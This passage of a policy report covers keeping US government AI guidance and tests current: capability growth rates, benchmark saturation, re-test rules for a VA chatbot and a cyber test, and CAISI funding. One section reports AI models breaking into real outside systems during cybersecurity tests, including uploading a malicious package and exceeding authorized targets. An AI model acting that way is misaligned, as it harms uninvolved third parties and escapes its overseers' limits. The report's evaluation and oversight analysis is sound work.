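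If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to several government procedures and includes the older estimate for comparison.

| Procedure | Length | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government review of an unreleased model under Executive Order 14409 | up to 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
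| Public comment on NIST's uplift draft | 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| A large uplift study | 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| NIST's benchmark draft, from release to early December 2026 | 10 months | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| Annual review of a test | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose the best model has a two-hour horizon when testers build a set of software tasks that take up to eight hours. After two doublings of that horizon, or just over seven months, the best model will complete half of even the longest tasks. An annual review would come nearly five months later.

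METR has had this problem itself. Most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), and it introduced an expanded set in January 2026. By March, Cotra (2026) described METR's benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An official could not have determined from this result whether the model could do a week's skilled work.

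Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare, because testers need people to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a set of 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people complete each task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. If the best model's horizon is already 27 hours and keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach 32 hours in less than a month.

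### What the calculation leaves out

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put annual growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. However, a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, which may have biased the doubling time.

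The same percentage growth in the length of tasks a model can complete can also mean different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For the models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model can therefore get from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

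A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of 27-hour tasks, so an agency can't hand over that much work and expect it back finished. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR earlier found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that depends on reading a computer screen, partly because models interpreted images poorly. Models have since improved at this, but VA shouldn't assume that an agent clicking through claim forms is improving as fast as one that writes code.

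AI may be improving more slowly at work that computers can't check automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's latest tests include tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

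Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths they predict are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own internal work and 41 times as long as those Google found on its own. This gap is a good reason not to use the trend to predict when AI will take over an agency's work, but a weaker reason not to use it to plan tests, because most automated tests consist of the kind of clear, checkable tasks on which models are improving fastest.

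Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no measure with a constant unit, so nobody can say that one model is ten times as capable as another. Suppose the hardest part of a cyberattack would take an expert 20 hours. If the best model's horizon grows from six minutes to an hour, the attack is still far out of reach, but growth from ten hours to 100 may make it easy. Further growth to 1,000 hours adds little to the danger of this attack.

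Testers can therefore use the calculation to estimate roughly when a set of software tasks will become too easy. They still have to work out what is stopping a particular attacker before they can tell what that means for security.

### Test conditions that stopped being safe

Testers also make assumptions about where a test runs. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

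Other companies had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's August report *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had also entered three companies' systems during testing.

The testers had assumed that nothing a model did in a test could affect anyone outside it. With older models, this was usually true even when someone made a mistake in the setup, because a model that couldn't break into a practice server was unlikely to break into a real one. Suppose one test run in 1,000 is connected to the internet by accident. An evaluator who does 10,000 runs will have about ten of these. Probably nobody will notice if the model is weak, but with the same error rate, a strong model that leaves its assigned target half the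 time could attack a stranger's computer in about five of them.

Testers had also assumed that telling a model it was in a simulation was harmless. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Models can therefore mistake a real environment for a test, in addition to recognizing tests.

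OpenAI built a test for such behavior after its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face prompted it to. The test gives a model a very difficult or impossible cyber task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but evaluators would be unwise to relax their network controls, since one test can't cover every situation in which a model might go beyond its target.

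On 20 October 2026, the NSA, CAISSI, CISA and other agencies released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The guidance contains ten practices to help organizations plan for, recognize and contain incidents, and report them afterwards. NSA (2026) strongly encourages organizations to adopt the practices but doesn't require them to.

The guidance concerns "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions with real-world effects that their user didn't intend. NSA gives three examples:

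- an agent gets around restrictions and contacts systems or tools it isn't authorized to use;
- an agent moves sensitive data to a place where it shouldn't be;
- an agent finds and exploits a security flaw to gain unauthorized access.

By this definition, an agent that attacks a practice server on its tester's instructions hasn't caused an incident, but one that goes on to attack a real company has. The definition is less clear about near misses. If a firewall stops an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, the attempt may have no real-world effect. Evaluators should still record such attempts, because the next test may have a weaker firewall.

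The agencies published the guidance 82 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. NIST is allowing more time than that for comments on its uplift draft. However, the guidance is mainly about responding to incidents, and an incident can also spoil the test result, as cheating does.

An agency can make the same mistake in a test that doesn't involve hacking. Suppose VA tests an agent that files claims, using the records of 200 invented veterans, and someone accidentally connects it to the live claims system. The agent would file 200 false claims, which VA might start paying, whereas VA's old chatbot could only have given 200 wrong answers that nobody read.

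## How guidance and tests can be kept current

NIST can't rewrite its guidelines every time a developer releases a model, and agencies couldn't keep up if it did. But much of what agencies need from a guideline doesn't depend on the model. Whichever model the vendor installs, VA will have to compare its chatbot with its phone staff, test the rare and high-stakes questions separately, and have a named official accept the risk. The test questions, attacks and numbers will have to change much more often than these requirements.

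### A stable core with replaceable annexes

NIST could write a short core document and put everything that dates quickly into annexes, which it can replace one at a time.

| Part | Example for VA's chatbot | Example for a cyber test | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: purposes, duties and reporting rules | The chatbot must do no worse than phone staff on costly questions | Officials must know whether a model can break into a company's network unaided | Every few years, after public comment |
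| Methods annex | How many times to ask each question, and who marks the answers | Which tools and how much computing time the model gets | Once or twice a year, after expert review |
| Test annex | The questions, and the staff's current error rate | The tasks, and the score that counts as dangerous | Whenever the test's owner finds it out of date |

The core contains the reason for a threshold, and the test annex contains the number. If the error rate of VA's phone staff on costly questions falls from 5% to 4%, VA changes the number without changing the rule.

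Officials could change policy through an annex without anyone noticing. If they raised the permitted error rate there from 5% to 20%, the core's wording would stay the same, but it would protect far fewer widows. One safeguard is to let officials tighten a threshold at once but loosen it only through the slower process used to change the core.

The government already keeps some technical details separate from its general rules. NIST's 2001 security standard for encryption products, FIPS 140-2, listed the approved algorithms in annexes, which NIST revised without reissuing the standard. In NSPM-11, the White House set out general principles, ordered a separate classified annex, and left the test methods to the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress may want something similar for civilian agencies. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related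 Agencies Report* (2026) encourages NIST to consider adapting its AI Risk Management Framework to specific federal systems.

### Deciding when to update

The simplest method is to schedule regular reviews. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to review their AI guidance every year, and requires the same for the directive on autonomous weapons. The House Appropriations Committee wants NIST to update its AI resources for small businesses at least every two years. A fixed date lets people plan and stops them from putting off a review by claiming that nothing has happened. But if a test is equally likely to go out of date on any day of the year, an annual review leaves people relying on an outdated test for six months on average. Quarterly reviews would cut this to about six weeks but cost up to four times as much. Scheduled reviews also fail if busy officials approve last year's text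 without reading it.

A review should check whether anyone uses the guidance. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) found no shared method for measuring whether AI standards achieve their goals. Lane points out that people may fail to adopt a standard because they haven't heard of it, which publicity can fix, or because it doesn't suit their purpose. NIST can fix the second problem only by rewriting the standard.

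Agencies can catch problems sooner if they retest after specific events rather than on a fixed schedule. They can decide in advance that a new model version, a score near the test's maximum or a serious incident will prompt a new test. This works only if someone watches for these events and finds out when they happen. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill for a voluntary NIST program to track AI flaws. Through such a program, many agencies could learn about an incident that only one of them had seen.

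A trigger can also fail because it is set too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a model could score above about 84% only by passing faulty problems, so a trigger set at 90% would have fired too late. Evaluators should therefore determine the highest score a model can legitimately reach before they choose a trigger.

Held-out questions need replacing even if nobody leaks them, because the vendor could keep a copy whenever VA sends one to a chatbot on the vendor's servers. If VA replaces a fifth of its questions after each test, starting with the oldest, none of the originals will be left after five tests. A claims expert who can write and check four questions an hour would need 25 hours to replace 100. Cyber tasks take much longer, because experts may have to spend days trying out each one. The new items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which would make scores from different tests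 difficult to compare.

A result or permission with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. NSPM-11 sets such a limit on exceptions that let agencies keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against its policies. An exception, which may be for testing, can last at most a year, and the agency head has to report it to the White House within 30 days. An expiry date can fall at a bad time. VA shouldn't lose its chatbot in the busiest week of the year because a tester is ill, so a lapsed result could restrict the chatbot to routine questions instead of shutting it off. Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes a formality, so renewals should require new evidence.

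### Anchor questions

Testers can make old and new scores comparable by keeping some questions, called anchors, in every version of a test. Suppose chatbot A gets 80% of all questions right on VA's January test, and 80% of its 100 anchors. In July, chatbot B takes a new version with the same anchors and 400 new questions. It gets 90% of the anchors and 80% of the new questions right.

Someone who compared 80% in January with 80% on the fresh questions in July would think the chatbots were equally good. But the anchors show that B is better and the fresh questions are harder. A's odds of answering an anchor correctly are 4 to 1 and B's are 9 to 1, so B's odds are 2.25 times as high. If the same ratio holds for the fresh questions, on which B's odds are 4 to 1, A's odds would be about 1.8 to 1. A would therefore score about 64% on them. (This assumes that the questions within each group are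 about equally hard.)

A hundred anchors may be too few. If VA asks each one once and treats the two results as independent, the 95% interval for B's ten-point lead on the anchors runs from about 0 to 20 points. With 400 anchors, it would run from 5 to 15.

Anchors are also the questions most likely to leak, because VA uses them the longest. If B had learned the anchors in training, it would look better than it is. VA could retire a few anchors each time, but then it would have to compare distant test versions through the versions in between, and the errors would add up. If each link has a standard error of 2.5 points, a chain of four links has a standard error of about 5 points. Running the old model on the new test avoids the problem. This is easy with an open-weight model, but a developer may have withdrawn a closed one.

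### A re-test rule for the benefits chatbot

VA could combine these methods in a rule like this one. (All the figures are invented.)

1. Every night, VA asks the chatbot 100 costly questions, ten on each of ten topics. It also tries 20 hidden instructions on the file of an invented veteran. None of these items appear in the full test.
2. If the chatbot gets four or more questions on a topic wrong, staff take over that topic until VA finds the cause. If a hidden instruction works, VA cuts off the chatbot's access to records.
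3. VA repeats the full test within ten working days of a confirmed alarm, a new model version, a change in benefits law, or a wrong answer that cost somebody a benefit.
4. The chatbot fails if it does worse than phone staff on costly questions or reveals another person's records. The vendor must then restore the last version that passed.
5. After each full test, VA replaces a fifth of the questions other than the anchors.
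6. A pass lasts six months. After that, the chatbot may answer only routine questions until it passes again.
7. The head of the benefits office signs each result and publishes the date, the model version and the reason for the test.

Suppose the vendor replaces the model one Monday evening without telling VA. The new model is better at most things but gets half of the burial questions wrong, up from 5%. It has an 83% chance of setting off the alarm that night and a 97% chance by Tuesday night. With the old model, the ten topics together would cause a false alarm on about 1% of nights, or four times a year.

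Staff confirm that the chatbot's answers are wrong and start answering the burial questions themselves. VA should identify these questions with a simple word filter outside the chatbot, because the new model may be worse at recognizing them. The vendor then has to restore the old version if the new one fails the full test.

Checking topics separately matters because a single alarm for all 100 questions, with about the same rate of false alarms, would go off on only about a third of nights. With no nightly check, VA would rely on the six-month test and miss the change for three months on average. If veterans ask 100 questions about burial each month where a wrong answer costs them $8,000, they would get about 135 extra wrong answers in that time and lose about $1.1 million.

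The rule would still miss an update that affected only an eleventh topic, until somebody complained or VA repeated the full test.

### A re-test rule for a cyber test

A test of what a model could do for an attacker needs a different rule. Suppose CAISSI has 100 hacking tasks and considers a model dangerous if it solves 60 of them. (These figures are also invented.)

1. Each result names the exact model version, the testing software and the computing budget per task.
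2. A finding that this version can do something never expires. A finding that it can't expires after 90 days.
3. CAISSI tests again when the developer changes the model, when better testing software raises any model's score by ten points, when the best model solves 80 tasks, or when a model does something in the real world that the test suggested it couldn't.
4. For each round, CAISSI replaces most of the tasks, using software flaws found after the developer finished collecting training data. It keeps 20 anchors on computers the developer can't see into.
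5. A score less than ten points below the threshold counts as dangerous until CAISSI has tried a second set of tasks.
6. If CAISSI can't test a new version, it reports that version's ability as unknown.

Findings that a model can't do something need an expiry date because people may later find ways to get the same model to do it. The ten points in the fifth step are about two standard errors for a score near 60 on 100 tasks.

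Suppose a model scores 35 in January. In February, the developer trains it further on computer code and sells the new version under the old name. CAISI can't check the new version by sending hacking tasks through the public service, since the model might refuse them and the developer could copy them. But it could give the public version 200 harmless programming problems every week. If the share it solves rises from 50% to 65%, the increase is about three times its standard error, so CAISI should suspect a new model and ask for a copy to test.

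VA can enforce its rule through a contract, but CAISSI has only voluntary agreements. If the developer refuses to supply a copy, CAISSI has to report the new version's ability as unknown, and officials can no longer rely on January's score of 35. The rule would also not cover a version that only the developer's own staff use, even though that version could be stolen or escape from a test.

### Lessons from retiring old encryption

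NIST has decades of experience withdrawing cryptographic algorithms that have become unsafe. It gives each algorithm a status for each use, and evaluators could do the same for tests.

| NIST's status | Meaning for an algorithm | Possible meaning for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Agencies may use it | Agencies may base new decisions on it |
| Deprecated | Agencies may use it if they accept some risk | An official must sign a statement of its known faults |
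| Legacy use | Agencies may use it only on data it already protects | Evaluators may use it only to compare new models with old ones |
| Disallowed | Agencies may not use it | Agencies may not base decisions on it |

"Legacy use" would suit SWE-bench Verified, which is too unreliable for choosing a coding model but still offers a rough comparison with older ones.

NIST also gives agencies a long time to prepare. SHA-1 is an algorithm that produces a short fingerprint of a file. In 2005 researchers described a way to find two files with the same fingerprint faster than SHA-1's designers intended, and in 2017 others produced two such files. NIST had already restricted its use, and in December 2022 it told agencies to phase it out completely by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning. That timeline would be too long for an AI test, which would become useless long before agencies retired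 it.

NIST can have experts around the world attack a cryptographic algorithm for years before agencies need it, because publishing a good algorithm doesn't weaken it. Far fewer people can check a replacement AI test, since publishing the test would weaken it. Failure is also easier to prove in cryptography. Anyone can verify that two different files have the same fingerprint, but evaluators can rarely prove that a model has memorized a test. Agencies can copy NIST's statuses and its habit of preparing replacements early, but they need a much faster timetable.

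### Who would do the work

CAISI is the obvious body to maintain shared tests, but it has little money. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal year 2026 but no more than $10 million for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

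Writing a set of long software tasks can cost over a million dollars. If CAISI kept a set of tasks in each of five fields and replaced them all every year, writing them at that price would take more than half its budget, not including the cost of testing models.

The House Appropriations Committee proposed up to $15 million for fiscal year 2027, but the center's share would also have to fund a grant program on AI chip security. The committee proposed cutting NIST as a whole by $547 million. Congress has until 11 December to settle the year's funding, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

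Staffing is as big a problem as money. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that the center could use more resources and that skilled testers can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty". Short stays would bring in people who know the latest models, but the center also needs people who remember why a test question was dropped two years ago. Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, has warned that NIST is losing talent and institutional knowledge because of cuts, according to the American Institute of Physics. The center's last permanent director, Chris Fall, stayed only three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

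CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified cyber benchmark, has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The Brennan Center reports that nearly all of CISA's senior career officials have been forced out. The NSA may be able to build the benchmark without much help, but CISA knows the civilian networks that attackers would target.

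CAISI's legal basis is weak too. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Lutnick set the center's tasks in 2025, so a successor could change them. The committee passed a bill for a similar center in 2024, but it didn't become law. In June 2026 the committee unanimously approved another such bill, H.R. 9363. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, will have to introduce it again.

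Under the June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as H.R. 9363 is called:

- the center would get a place in law, but the provision would expire after five years;
- Congress could give it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though a separate spending law would have to provide the money;
- the Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, paying them up to the vice president's salary;
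- the center would define which frontier systems it covers, and update the definition when its director thinks fit;
- it would consult developers before publishing guidelines;
- it could publish its evaluations but wouldn't have to, and would have no power to regulate.

Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year but withdrew an amendment to provide it because nobody yet knows the right figure, Roll Call reports. He also withdrew an amendment to let the center hire as many technical experts as it needs, according to the House Science Committee's record. He is working with Trahan on a broader draft that would combine the center's legal status with limits on state AI laws. Combining them could delay the center's funding, since people who support better testing may oppose the limits. Another bill in Congress, H.R. 8516, also has a section on the center.

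A law would make the center harder to abolish, but H.R. 9363 wouldn't require it to keep its tests current. Congress could fix this with a small change to the bill, which already requires an annual report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages. The report could also list the tests the center had retired that year and those it still used despite known faults. The Wilson Center similarly suggests that Congress require regular public reports on the Action Plan's recommendations.

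Agencies and researchers could share the work of keeping guidance and tests current. The Action Plan calls for them to meet at least twice a year, and they could use these meetings to compare failures and agree on which methods to retire. But the length of software tasks that models can complete is roughly tripling every six months, so the meetings are too infrequent for deciding when to replace individual test tasks.

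Outside contractors can write new tasks faster than a small government office can, but the government should own the tasks and keep a record of everyone who has seen them. Otherwise it could lose its test when a contract ends, or find that the contractor has sold similar tasks to a developer.

Developers know their models best and can afford to write expensive tests, but they also want their models to score well. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and built the newer version of ExploitBench on which its own model did so well. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but a company may unintentionally choose tasks that suit its model. Evaluators can check for this by comparing a model's lead over its rivals on its developer's tasks with its lead on everyone else's. If the lead is 20 points on the developer's tasks and five on the others, the extra 15 may come from the developer having written the test.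 A simple precaution is to leave a developer's own tasks out of its model's official score.

### Do agencies need tests to stay the same?

An official who wants fewer updates could make four arguments:

- vendors and agencies need to know the requirements before they spend money;
- every revision costs agencies staff time;
- people can't compare scores from different versions;
- officials who can change a test often can change it to get the result they want.

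Vendors need to know the requirements, but they don't need to see the test questions, so VA can replace the questions without being unfair. For example, a company that signs a contract in January should know that its chatbot must match VA's phone staff on costly questions. If VA decides in June that the chatbot must also resist instructions hidden in photographs, the vendor may need time and perhaps more money to meet the new requirement.

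Staff time is a good reason not to revise the core document. If 25 agencies each spent 40 hours adapting to a revision, monthly revisions would take 12,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time employees. But if GSA replaced hidden questions in a shared test on USAi, the other agencies would only have to read the new scores.

Anchors address most of the concern about comparing scores, but they don't work when the job itself changes, for example when VA's chatbot starts filing claims instead of explaining them. Little is lost by starting again in that case, because the old scores measured a different job.

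The risk of manipulation is harder to deal with. If a model that officials favor fails by two points and they replace the questions a week later, even an honest replacement will look suspicious. They can reduce the suspicion by committing in advance to what will trigger a replacement, running the old and new versions side by side once, and publishing both scores. Tests of political neutrality need more protection because there is no obviously cautious direction in which to change them, so any change should go through the slower process with public comment. Outsiders can't see what changed in a classified benchmark, so independent assessors with clearances would have to check the record of changes as well as the tasks.
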